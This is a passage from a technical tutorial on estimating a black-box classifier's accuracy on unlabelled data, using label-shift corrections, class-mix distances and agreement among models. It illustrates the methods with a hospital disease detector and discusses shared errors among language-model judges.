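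Quantification is the field that studies how to estimate how common each class is in unlabelled data. Simply counting the predicted labels gives a biased estimate when the class proportions change. Moreo (2025) points out in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that quantification researchers already used the correction above, which they called "adjusted classify and count", before Lipton and colleagues rediscovered it as black-box shift estimation.

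### More than two classes

With k classes, the source confusion matrix supplies a k-by-k matrix C, whose entry Cᵢⱼ is the share of source inputs of true class j that received label i. Let r now be the list of predicted shares on the target data and q the list of true shares. Then

r = Cq, so q = C⁻¹r, and accuracy = Σ qⱼCⱼⱼ.

*LEAP* (Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2025) uses the same equations to estimate the whole target confusion matrix. It multiplies every source count for class j by qⱼ/pⱼ, where pⱼ is the source share of that class, and adjusts for the size of the dataset. The resulting matrix includes the number of missed cases, which for the hospital is an estimated 125 diseased patients among the 2,250 "negative" results.

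The calculation requires three conditions. First, the shift must be a label shift. Second, every class in the target data must also occur in the source data, since otherwise C has no column for it. Third, C must have an inverse, so no column can be a weighted sum of the others. With two classes, this third condition is a + b ≠ 1. A detector that flags 60% of diseased patients and 60% of healthy ones will flag 60% of any population, so its counts don't show how common the disease is. The detector need not be accurate. Edwards and colleagues note that the correction works even for a test that flags healthy people more often than sick ones, as long as we know both rates.

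A matrix can have an inverse and still be close to having none. Consider a model that sorts scans into three classes and often confuses benign with malignant lesions:

| Returned label | Truly healthy | Truly benign | Truly malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Benign | 5% | 50% | 40% |
| Malignant | 5% | 40% | 50% |

If 58% of the returned labels are "healthy", 21% "benign" and 21% "malignant", the solution is 60% healthy, 20% benign and 20% malignant. If the returned labels are 58%, 22% and 20%, the solution becomes 60%, 30% and 10%. Shifting one percentage point of the labels from malignant to benign moves both estimated shares by ten points, because the last two columns are so similar. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging classes that the model can't distinguish. The merged estimate is stable here because the combined share of benign and malignant lesions is 40%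 in both cases.

The accuracy estimate is also stable, at 74% in both cases, because the model is right on half of the benign lesions and half of the malignant ones. Noise in the estimated proportions affects the accuracy estimate only if the model's accuracy differs between the classes involved.

### How noisy the correction is

With two classes, the correction divides any error in the flagged share by a + b − 1. For the hospital's detector that is 0.80, so the error grows only slightly. Suppose instead that a detector flags 90% of diseased patients and 85% of healthy ones, so that a + b − 1 is only 0.05. If it flags 87% of the new scans, the formulas give 40% diseased and an accuracy of 45%. If it flags 88%, they give 60% diseased and an accuracy of 60%. With a few thousand scans, the flagged share could easily differ by that one percentage point by chance.

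Lipton and colleagues prove a general bound. Let w be the list of ratios qⱼ/pⱼ, n the number of labelled source inputs and m the number of target inputs. With high probability, the squared error in the estimated ratios is at most

(constant / σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m).

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared ratios, and σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix when its entries are shares of all source inputs. If the matrix has no inverse, σ is zero. For the hospital's detector, σ is about 0.39, compared with 0.5 for a perfect detector on the same scans. For the detector that flags nearly everything, σ is about 0.02, so the bound on the error is about 20 times as large for the same data and shift. Lipton and colleagues' procedure for retraining a classifier makes no correction when σ falls below a chosen limit. Collecting more unlabelled scans has a limited effect on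 the bound, because its first term depends on the number of labelled source scans.

Rogan and Gladen gave a formula for the uncertainty in the two-class case. With N target scans, and with m₁ diseased and m₀ healthy patients in the source data, the variance of the estimated q is

[ r(1 − r)/N + q²·a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − q)²·b(1 − b)/m₀ ] / (a + b − 1)².

For the hospital, this gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points on the share of diseased patients and about one point on the accuracy. These figures cover only sampling error and assume that label shift holds.

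A small validation study can make the correction much less precise. Edwards and colleagues give the example of a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests (5.3%) were positive. A separate validation study had found a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the specificity, which the validation study had measured on only 32 uninfected women.

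Sometimes the formula gives an impossible answer. Under label shift, the hospital's detector should flag between 15% of scans (if nobody is ill) and 95% (if everybody is). If it flagged 10%, the estimated share of diseased patients would be −6%. A slightly negative value may be due to chance, but a clearly negative one means that the old error rates don't apply to the new data. This check takes no extra work, but it is weak because it detects a problem only when the flagged share is below 15% or above 95%.

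Several refinements keep the estimates within reasonable limits. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a variant that penalises ratios far from 1, and *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) develops a Bayesian version. Both still assume label shift.

### Results when the assumption holds

Volpi and colleagues tested the step that converts counts into an accuracy estimate on 29 two-class datasets and 24 with more classes. For each dataset they drew 1,000 test samples of 100 inputs, choosing the class proportions at random each time but keeping the distribution of inputs within each class the same. Label shift therefore held by design, so the results show how the method performs in favourable conditions.

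The version that uses only predicted labels worked well with two classes but much worse with more. Volpi and colleagues improved it by estimating the class proportions with a stronger quantification method, which trains its own small classifier on the labelled source data and uses that classifier's probabilities. They then applied the tested model's confusion matrix to these proportions. The tested model still only needs to return labels, so the method is useful for black-box models.

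When the class proportions had barely changed, reusing the source accuracy was often better than any of the corrections. Volpi and colleagues also put ranges around their estimates by resampling the test data, but these ranges missed the true accuracy too often. Their later paper, *Uncertainty-aware classifier accuracy prediction under prior probability shift* (2026), proposes three methods that return a range with each estimate. One of them often gave the best balance between an accurate estimate and a good range.

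### Measuring the distance from a reference mix

The other approach compares the proportions of predicted classes with the proportions we would expect. One of the scores that Deng and colleagues tested, Class Transport Distance, does this using only top-1 predictions. They use equal proportions for every class as the reference.

The score is the smallest share of predictions that would have to change class to match the reference, just as for confidence optimal transport with one-hot vectors. Let tⱼ be the predicted share of class j and sⱼ its reference share. Class j can keep the smaller of the two, and every other prediction has to move. The share that moves is therefore

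distance = 1 − Σ min(tⱼ, sⱼ) = ½ Σ |tⱼ − sⱼ|.

Statisticians call this the total variation distance. For the hospital's 55% "positive" and 45% "negative", compared with equal shares, it is 0.05.

If the reference mix is the true class mix of the target data, the distance cannot exceed the error rate. To see why, imagine correcting every wrong prediction. The predicted shares would then match the true ones, and the number of predictions moved would equal the number of errors. The smallest number of moves that matches the shares can't exceed this. Hence

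accuracy ≤ 1 − distance.

Opposite errors cancel in the counts, so the accuracy may be far below this limit. In World B, the distance is 0.05, which puts the limit at 95%, but the actual accuracy is 50%.

Deng and colleagues used the distance as a score that should rise as accuracy falls, not as a bound. They ran 11 image classifiers on many shifted datasets, most of which they made by corrupting ordinary test images. To ImageNet photographs, for example, they applied 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, each at five strengths. The distance's R² with true accuracy averaged 0.935. Average thresholded confidence reached 0.891 and the nuclear norm 0.984, but both need more than the predicted classes. The distance did much better than thresholded confidence on bird species (0.970 against 0.761) but worse on photographs with simulated three-dimensional effects such as fog (0.875 against 0.985).

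Deng and colleagues also tested whether the scores could rank different models on the same data, using 180 ImageNet classifiers and smaller groups for other tasks. The average rank correlation with true performance was 0.781 for the distance and 0.883 for the nuclear norm. On sketches of ImageNet objects, the distance reached 0.978. On ImageNet-A, a difficult collection with unequal class sizes, it was −0.211, so the distance tended to rank the worse models higher.

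The score is misleading when classes differ in size. If 10% of a clinic's patients are ill, even a perfect detector's predictions have a distance of 0.40 from equal shares. To test this, Deng and colleagues made versions of the corrupted ImageNet data in which the rarest class had between 10% and 80% as many images as the most common. The distance correlated only weakly with accuracy at every level of imbalance, whereas average confidence remained reliable.

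The hospital could replace the equal shares with proportions from its own records. Proportions from the confusion-matrix correction would not be useful, because the correction chooses them so that the old error rates reproduce the counts. The distance would then only reflect the assumption that the error rates have not changed.

Even with a good reference mix, the distance gives only an upper limit on accuracy. Estimating accuracy from the distance still requires labelled datasets with similar shifts. Deng and colleagues used artificially corrupted images for this, but the hospital has labels only for scans from its old scanner.

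### Ninety per cent or at most eighty

The two approaches can contradict each other. Suppose the hospital also has a detector for another disease, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Half of its 1,000 source scans came from patients with the disease, and it flagged 50% of all the scans. On the new scanner it flags 3,500 of 5,000 scans, or 70%.

Under label shift, the share of diseased patients is (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 75%, and the accuracy is 90%. If the share is still 50%, only 2,500 patients are diseased, so at least 1,000 of the 3,500 flagged scans are false alarms and the accuracy is at most 80%.

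| Target scans | Label shift | Half diseased, none missed | Half diseased, sensitivity still 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, disease | 3,375 | 2,500 | 2,250 |
| Flagged, no disease | 125 | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Not flagged, no disease | 1,125 | 1,500 | 1,250 |
| Not flagged, disease | 375 | 0 | 250 |
| Correct answers | 4,500 (90%) | 4,000 (80%) | 3,500 (70%) |

Every column has 3,500 flagged scans, so we cannot tell from the counts which one is right. The 80% figure is also optimistic, because the detector would have to find every diseased patient to reach it. If sensitivity is still 90% and only specificity has fallen, accuracy is 70%.

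Knowing the true share of diseased patients would help. If that share is q and the detector flags a share r of the scans, the accuracy must lie between |1 − q − r| and 1 − |q − r|. If the hospital learns that half of the patients are ill, the accuracy is between 20% and 80%. The hospital can also rule out label shift, under which the detector would have flagged about 50% of the scans. If the hospital instead learns that 75% are ill, the accuracy is between 45% and 95%. Label shift and its estimate of 90% are then plausible, but the prevalence can't confirm them.

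The hospital might get the prevalence from confirmed diagnoses or a disease registry. It has to be the prevalence among the same patients, because a national rate may be far from the rate in a clinic that receives only suspicious cases. It also has to be measured independently of the detector. If doctors record a diagnosis mainly because the detector flagged the scan, false alarms will raise the recorded prevalence and make the detector look accurate. An error of five percentage points in the prevalence can move the upper limit on accuracy by the same amount.

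If the hospital has no figure for the new prevalence, it can still ask whether there is any reason for the prevalence to have changed. A new scanner alone wouldn't change it, so if the same doctors are referring the same kinds of patients, a rise from 50% to 75% is hard to explain, and the hospital should assume that accuracy is at most 80%. If the scanner came with a new cancer clinic, the rise is believable.

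Prevalence becomes much more informative when the hospital knows it separately for flagged and unflagged patients. Moreo proves that, with two classes, a perfect method of estimating prevalence in any group would also give the accuracy exactly. We need only apply it to the two groups:

accuracy = r × (share of flagged patients who are ill) + (1 − r) × (share of unflagged patients who are healthy).

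Overall prevalence is the same in both worlds, but in World A 86% of flagged patients and 6% of unflagged ones have the disease, while in World B 50% of both groups do. A hospital that investigates every flagged patient will learn the rate among them in the normal course of its work. To learn the rate among unflagged patients, it would have to examine some of them too.

### Testing for label shift

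A statistical test can easily show that the counts have changed. For the second detector, the rise from 50% to 70% is about 12 standard errors, so it isn't due to chance. Lipton and colleagues prove that, when the three conditions for the correction hold, the predicted shares change if and only if the true class proportions do. The test therefore detects a change in prevalence only if we already assume label shift. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) has the same condition in a different setting, where a change in the inputs implies a change in the class mix if the distribution of inputs within each class is fixed.

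Lipton and colleagues also describe a way to use the images to check whether label shift holds. The hospital would weight its source scans to match the estimated new proportions. In the example above, each diseased scan would count 1.5 times and each healthy one 0.5 times. If label shift holds, the average features of the weighted source scans should be about the same as those of the new scans. The check needs no access to the model, but scans from a new scanner will often fail it because of harmless differences, such as slightly different contrast. Passing it wouldn't rule out World B either, because Worlds A and B contain the same images.

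Recent work uses target outcomes to get stronger evidence. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) presents a test for users who already have a proposed correction, perhaps from a regulator, and receive correct labels one at a time. The test checks whether the correction fits the labels so far but does not estimate the size of the shift. *Survival Inference with Label-Shifted, Label-Censored Source Data and Unlabeled Target Data* (2025) includes a bootstrap test, which resamples the data to see how much variation chance would produce. On one complete survival dataset, this test did not reject label shift (p = 0.104). This result only weakly supports the label-shift assumption, because a test can also fail to reject a false assumption when the data are few or noisy.

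*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) makes a weaker assumption, which may be easier to defend. The share of diseased patients can change differently at each age, as long as patients of the same age and disease status have similar symptoms in both datasets. A hospital whose new patients are older could apply this idea by measuring the detector's error rates for each age group and correcting the counts within each one.

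If the hospital has another detector for the same disease, it can also check the label-shift assumption using only predicted labels. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) points out that, under label shift, every usable classifier should lead to the same estimate of prevalence. Suppose the other detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 80% each. If it flags 65% of the new scans, the correction gives 75% diseased, which matches the first detector's estimate. If it flags 50%, the correction gives 50%, and the hospital should stop relying on label shift. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because specks that both detectors mistake for lesions would raise both estimates.

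## Estimating from agreement when models err independently

If the hospital runs two other detectors for the same disease on its new scans, it can estimate the accuracy of all three from how often they agree. It needs no labelled data, not even the source scans, but the models must err independently. We call the two extra detectors reference models, meaning models for the same task that the evaluator owns or can query.

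Accurate models must agree often, since each is right on most inputs. But models that agree often aren't necessarily accurate, because they can make the same mistakes. Independence determines how often they do, which makes it possible to calculate accuracy from agreement.

### Three agreement rates give three error rates

Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of two models, and let e₁₂ be the share of inputs on which both are wrong. Both are then right on 1 − e₁ − e₂ + e₁₂ of the inputs. With only two classes, two wrong models must return the same label, so the models agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement is therefore

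a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂.

If the errors are independent, e₁₂ = e₁e₂, and the equation becomes

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

The quantity 1 − 2e is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong. A single pair of models gives one equation with two unknowns. A third model adds one unknown but two equations, so we can solve for all three:

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

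| Pair of models | Agreement | 2a − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.62 | 0.24 |

For model 1 this gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, so model 1 has an error rate of 10%. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.4, so the other two have error rates of 20% and 30%.

The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the error rates 90%, 80% and 70%. Both solutions give the same agreement rates, because swapping the true class of every input reverses which predictions are correct without changing the predictions themselves. The usual remedy is to assume that most of the models are better than random. This is a mild assumption for commercial detectors, unless the codes for "positive" and "negative" have been swapped.

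With 5,000 scans, the standard error of model 1's estimated error rate is about 1.1 percentage points. The standard error would be much larger if either reference model were nearly guessing, because the formula divides by 2a₂₃ − 1, which would then be close to zero.

Here, the independence assumption excludes World B. Models that are no better than chance agree on about half of the scans if they err independently. If they agree much more often, they must be making the same mistakes.

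### When one class is harder than the other

The calculation above assumes that the models' errors are independent across all inputs. Most of the literature makes a weaker assumption, conditional independence, which means that the errors are independent within each true class. The difference matters when every model errs more often on the same class. Suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients are ill, and that each of three models misses 40% of the ill patients and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones. Each model is wrong on 8.5% of patients, but the formula above gives 7.2%, because all three models err more often on the ill.

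Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, deal with this by using covariances. Code "positive" as +1 and "negative" as −1, and let μᵢ be the average label that model i returns. The covariance of two models is then 2aᵢⱼ − 1 − μᵢμⱼ. Under conditional independence, they prove that it equals

(1 − b²)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1).

Here πᵢ is model i's balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity and specificity, and b is the share of diseased patients minus the share of healthy ones. So the covariance between two models is again the product of one number from each, vᵢ = √(1 − b²) × (2πᵢ − 1), and three models are enough to find all three numbers. A table of such products is a rank-one matrix, and with many models its leading eigenvector gives the vᵢ from all the pairs at once, up to a common factor. Sorting the models by vᵢ ranks them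 by balanced accuracy even if b is unknown.

Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, go on to find each model's sensitivity and specificity:

sensitivity = ½ (1 + μ + v √((1 − b)/(1 + b))),

specificity = ½ (1 − μ + v √((1 + b)/(1 − b))).

Suppose the hospital's detector agrees with one reference model on 78.5% of the new scans and with another on 74%, and the reference models agree with each other on 71%. The detector and the first reference model each flag 55% of the scans, so μ is 0.1 for both. The second flags 50%, so its μ is 0. The covariances are then 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, and the detector's v is √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = 0.8. If half the patients are ill, b is 0, and the formulas give a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85%. Without using any diagnoses from the new scans, the hospital gets the same rates it measured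 on its old scanner.

If the hospital doesn't know b, it can estimate b from the labels of three models. For each scan, it subtracts each model's average label from the label that model returned and multiplies the three results. Dividing the average of these products by v₁v₂v₃ gives α, and b = −α/√(4 + α²). Jaffe and colleagues offer a second method, which tries many values of b and keeps the one that makes the models' labels most probable. This method requires all the models to be jointly independent, whereas the first requires this only for every group of three.

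With more than two classes, they split the problem into a series of two-class ones, such as "malignant" against everything else. Each split gives the share of one class and the chance that a model labels it correctly, and these two quantities for all classes are enough to compute accuracy. They prove that the averages and covariances from such splits do not generally determine the rest of the confusion matrix, so we may not learn which wrong labels a model returns.

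Merging classes can also break the independence assumption. Suppose two models each label 5% of healthy scans and 40% of benign ones as malignant, erring independently within each class, and there are three healthy scans for every benign one. If the healthy and benign classes are merged, each model gives a false alarm on 13.75% of the merged group. Independent models would both do so on 1.9% of the group, but these two do so on 4.2%, because most of their false alarms are on benign scans.

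### Dawid and Skene's method

Dawid and Skene published the best-known method for this problem in 1979. It estimates the full confusion matrix of every model, for any number of classes, by alternating between two guesses:

1. Guess the true class of every input, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate each model's confusion matrix and the share of each class.
3. Use these matrices and shares to recalculate the probability of each class for every input.
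4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of the first guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability of a class is proportional to its share multiplied by each model's chance of returning the label it did if that class were correct. The three models have error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and this example assumes that half of the patients are ill. If only the third model returns "negative", the products are 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.108 for disease and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.007 for no disease, so the probability of disease is 94%. If only the first model returns "positive", the probability of disease is 49%, because one good model almost balances two weaker ones. A majority vote would treat both cases as two-to-one decisions.

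A model's estimated accuracy is the average probability of the labels it returned. The procedure is an example of expectation–maximisation, so no round makes the observed labels less probable. But Parisi and colleagues point out that it often stops at a local maximum, where no small change improves the solution although a better one exists elsewhere. The result therefore depends on the first guess. They found that weighting the models by vᵢ usually gave a better starting point than a majority vote.

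The method also needs at least three models. With two classes and m models, it has 2m + 1 unknowns: the prevalence, and a sensitivity and specificity for each model. The data give the share of each of the 2ᵐ possible combinations of predicted labels, which amounts to 2ᵐ − 1 separate numbers because the shares sum to one. Three models give seven numbers for seven unknowns, so the independence assumption can't be tested. A fourth model makes a test possible, because there are then fifteen numbers for nine unknowns.

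### Two models in two populations

A hospital with only one reference model can use a method that Hui and Walter published in 1980 for diagnostic tests. It applies two tests to two populations with different prevalences. Suppose the hospital runs its detector and the first reference model on 1,000 emergency patients and 1,000 outpatients, all on the new scanner:

| Labels returned | Emergency patients | Outpatients |
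|---|---|---|
| Both "positive" | 525 | 195 |
| Detector "positive", reference "negative" | 105 | 115 |
| Detector "negative", reference "positive" | 95 | 145 |
| Both "negative" | 275 | 545 |

Each column has three free numbers, which makes six in all. If each model's error rates are the same in both groups, there are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences. The solution is a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85% for the detector, 90% and 80% for the reference model, and a prevalence of 60% among emergency patients and 20% among outpatients. The detector's accuracy is therefore 91% on emergency patients and 87% on outpatients. As before, there is also a mirror-image solution in which both models are worse than random.

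The method requires the models' errors to be independent given the true label, each model's error rates to be the same in both groups, and prevalence to differ between the groups. The second condition is doubtful here, because emergency patients often have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. The counts provide only six numbers for six unknowns, so the hospital can't use them to test any of these conditions.

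*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (Slote and Lee, 2024) applied the method to machine-learning classifiers. Slote and Lee trained two models on separate columns of a breast-cancer dataset and tested them on 369 tumours, which they split into two populations by clustering the tumours' features. They estimated that one model missed 45.3% of the cancers and the other 31.0%, while the true figures were 45.1% and 21.1%. The 95% intervals for the error rates were wide enough to contain all the true values, but neither interval for the prevalence of cancer in the two populations contained the true value.

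Their second test was less successful. They used census records to predict which adults earned more than $50,000 a year, with women and men as the two populations. The intervals for all four error rates missed the true values:

| Model | Error | Estimated | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | False positives | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Logistic regression | False negatives | 39.2% | 55.4% |
| Random forest | False positives | 1.0% | 9.4% |
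| Random forest | False negatives | 20.7% | 47.7% |

Together with the estimated prevalences, these rates imply accuracies of about 90% and 94%, but the true accuracies were 82% and 81%. The two models used different columns, but a person with an unusual income for their circumstances is hard for any model to classify, so the errors probably overlapped. The error rates may also have differed between women and men. The intervals were narrow even though the estimates were too high, because they measure only sampling error.

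### What shared mistakes do to the estimate

Suppose three models each have an error rate of 20%. If their errors were independent, any two would both be wrong on 4% of inputs. Now suppose models 1 and 2 are both wrong on 12% of inputs, perhaps because their developers trained them on the same images, while model 3's errors are independent of theirs.

| Pair | Both wrong | Agreement | 2a − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
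| 1 and 2 | 12% | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 1 and 3 | 4% | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 2 and 3 | 4% | 0.68 | 0.36 |

For models 1 and 2, (1 − 2e)² is now 0.68, which gives an accuracy of about 91% instead of 80%. For model 3 it is 0.36 × 0.36 / 0.68 = 0.19, which gives about 72%, so the one model with independent errors gets the lowest estimate. The hospital therefore can't tell whether an estimate is too high or too low unless it knows which models share mistakes.

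Models can break the assumption without sharing any training data, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose half of the scans are easy, with an error rate of 2% for every model, and half are hard, with an error rate of 38%. Each model is wrong on 20% of all scans. Even if the errors are independent among the easy scans and among the hard ones, two models are wrong together on 7.2% of scans instead of 4%. The method therefore estimates an accuracy of 85% for all three models instead of 80%. Subtle lesions are hard for most detectors, so the hospital should expect some of this bias.

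Four or more models provide a partial check. In a rank-one matrix, the covariance of models 1 and 2 times the covariance of models 3 and 4 must equal the covariance of models 1 and 3 times the covariance of models 2 and 4. If the two products differ by more than chance allows, some of the models share errors. Parisi and colleagues analyse a "cartel", a group of models that all predict the same wrong target, and prove that it makes the covariance matrix rank two. If every model predicts the same wrong target, however, the matrix has rank one again, and the method accurately estimates how well the models predict that target. This would happen in World B if all the detectors responded to the specks.

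The hospital can also measure how many of the 1,000 source scans its models get wrong together. Many shared errors are a good reason not to use the method, but finding few is only mildly reassuring, because the new scanner may produce image flaws that cause all the models to err at once.

### A monitor for a haemorrhage detector

In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025), radiologists at Stanford tested agreement as a check on a black-box product, a detector of bleeding inside the skull that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale. The detector returns a yes-or-no answer and marks suspicious slices of the scan. Their Ensembled Monitoring Model consists of five neural networks trained for the same task on 18,370 public scans. For each new scan, it reports how many of the five agree with the detector.

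| Agreement on 2,919 head scans | Detector right | Detector wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agreed with the detector | 1,479 | 138 | 91.5% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 65.1% |
| All scans | 2,327 | 592 | 79.7% |

Answers were more likely to be right when the programs agreed, but the detector was still wrong in 138 of the 1,617 unanimous cases, or about one in twelve. If the detector and the five networks each had an accuracy of 80% and erred independently, about one unanimous answer in 4,000 would be wrong. The totals imply that 117 of the 138 were haemorrhages that all six programs missed. Fang and colleagues found that most of the 138 involved very faint bleeding or features that looked like bleeding, and they warn that unanimous mistakes could give doctors false confidence.

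The monitor is meant to grade single cases, so that a radiologist knows which answers to check more carefully. For example, if the detector returns "positive" and at most two of the five networks agree, the radiologist should have less confidence in the answer. When 30% of patients had a haemorrhage, reviewing such cases improved accuracy by 4.7% relative to the detector alone, with 0.89% unnecessary reviews. Reviewing doubtful "negative" answers was also worthwhile at that prevalence, but at 15% and 5% the gain didn't justify the extra work.

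The monitor doesn't estimate the detector's overall accuracy. All five networks agreed with the detector on 55% of the scans, but the detector was right on 80%. To estimate accuracy from agreement, a hospital would need to know how often the detector is right at each level of agreement. Fang and colleagues could calculate this for their own scans, 45% of which showed a haemorrhage, because they had the correct diagnoses. The rates would be different in a hospital where haemorrhages are rarer or the scanner produces new kinds of flaw. Fang and colleagues suggest tracking agreement over time, since a sudden shift may mean the detector's performance has changed.

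### Shared errors among language models

Researchers have measured shared errors most extensively in language models, partly because people now use one model to grade another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%.

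Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A stronger reference model's errors may therefore be less independent of the black-box model's errors.

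With more than two classes, models that are wrong on the same question can give different answers. If they chose their wrong answers at random, they would often disagree, revealing that at least one was wrong. When one wrong option is tempting, they are more likely to agree on it, and much of this evidence of error is lost. In a test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

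Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, translates the overlap into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. If k models have an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

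independent votes, which is 9 / 4.13 = 2.18 here. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer and included many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors are really matters of opinion. Differences in difficulty, as measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

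A correlation of this size would greatly affect an accuracy estimate. For three two-class models that each have an error rate of 20%, with a correlation of 0.39 between every pair, the triple formula gives an accuracy of 89% instead of the true 80%.

Dawid and Skene's method doesn't solve the problem. In Kohli's tests, neither this method nor weighting the votes by accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers. The method scores each model against the combined answer, so any mistake in that answer raises the estimated accuracy of the models that made it.

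Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested the resulting error rates more directly in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They asked 15 models whether claims were true and measured how often two models both accepted a false one. This can't happen more often than either model accepts false claims, so the lower of the two error rates from Dawid and Skene's method should be an upper limit. The measured rate exceeded that limit for 132 of the 379 combinations of model pair and dataset, including 51 of the 78 pairs tested on claims about film reviews. In each of these cases, the method must have underestimated the error rate of at least one model.

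Choosing models from different families helped only a little. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. Shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%, because about half of them would have occurred even if models with the same error rates had erred independently. A hospital that buys its reference model from another vendor should therefore not assume the errors are independent.

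### Modelling the dependence or doing without independence

The statistical model can include the shared errors. Kohli describes CARE, a 2025 method that models the correlations between judges and reduces errors in the combined answer by up to 25%. Such methods have more unknowns than Dawid and Skene's, so they need more models or more assumptions about how the errors overlap.

Another approach adds facts about the classes. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses logical rules, such as that nothing is both a city and an animal, or that every cat is an animal. If one classifier labels a phrase a city and another labels it an animal, at least one is wrong, even if every other model agrees with them. The method looks for the error rates and true classes that best satisfy these rules and the further rule that a model with a low error rate is usually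 right.

They tested it on 553,940 noun phrases with six classifiers and seven mutually exclusive categories. The estimated error rates were off by about 2.5 percentage points per classifier, compared with 3.8 for the next-best method. On a similar task without logical rules, Dawid and Skene's method was about 15 times further from the true error rates than treating the majority vote as correct, though on a set of brain recordings it was slightly closer. The hospital could use such rules if its software also labelled types of disease, because if a scan is marked "subdural haemorrhage" but not "haemorrhage", at least one of those labels must be wrong.

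Gorbett and colleagues apply the same idea to pairs of opposite claims. A model that accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72 must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing which claim is true. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer "yes", this check found between 30% and 78% of the shared mistakes, depending on the dataset. It misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. It also requires a question that can be reversed, so it can't be used on a detector that only takes scans as input.

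Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, makes no assumption about how errors are related. Instead of a single estimate, the method finds every set of accuracies that is logically possible given how often the models agree and disagree. The simplest case follows from the first equation of this section. Because e₁₂ can't be negative,

e₁ + e₂ ≥ 1 − a₁₂.

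Two models that disagree on 30% of inputs must have error rates that add up to at least 30%. In the example of three models with shared mistakes, the pairwise disagreement rates are 16%, 32% and 32%, so the average error rate must be at least 13.3%. The true average is 20%, so the bound is correct but loose.

Such a bound can serve as an alarm. Suppose the hospital requires an accuracy of at least 90% from both its detector and the first reference model. If both met this requirement, their error rates would add up to at most 20%. But they disagree on 21.5% of the new scans, so at least one of them falls short. In this example, the reference model does, with an accuracy of 85%, but the hospital can't tell that from the predicted labels.

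*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) sets a separate requirement for each class. Since the number of inputs in each class is unknown, the procedure must consider every possible combination of class sizes. In the example, two graders, one of them GPT-4, decide which of two answers is better or whether they are tied. Each grader should match the experts' verdict at least half of the time in every class. The second grader matched it in only 25% of the cases in which the experts preferred the first answer. The alarm is meant to detect such failures from the graders' disagreements alone.

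These alarms are reliable when they sound, because they depend only on counting, but the absence of an alarm is little evidence that the models are accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel points out that if two experts agree completely, no evaluation of them can be ruled out, including one in which both are always wrong. If the new scanner causes the detector and its reference models to make the same mistakes, they will still agree and no alarm will sound.

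## Estimating by comparison with models trained on the source data

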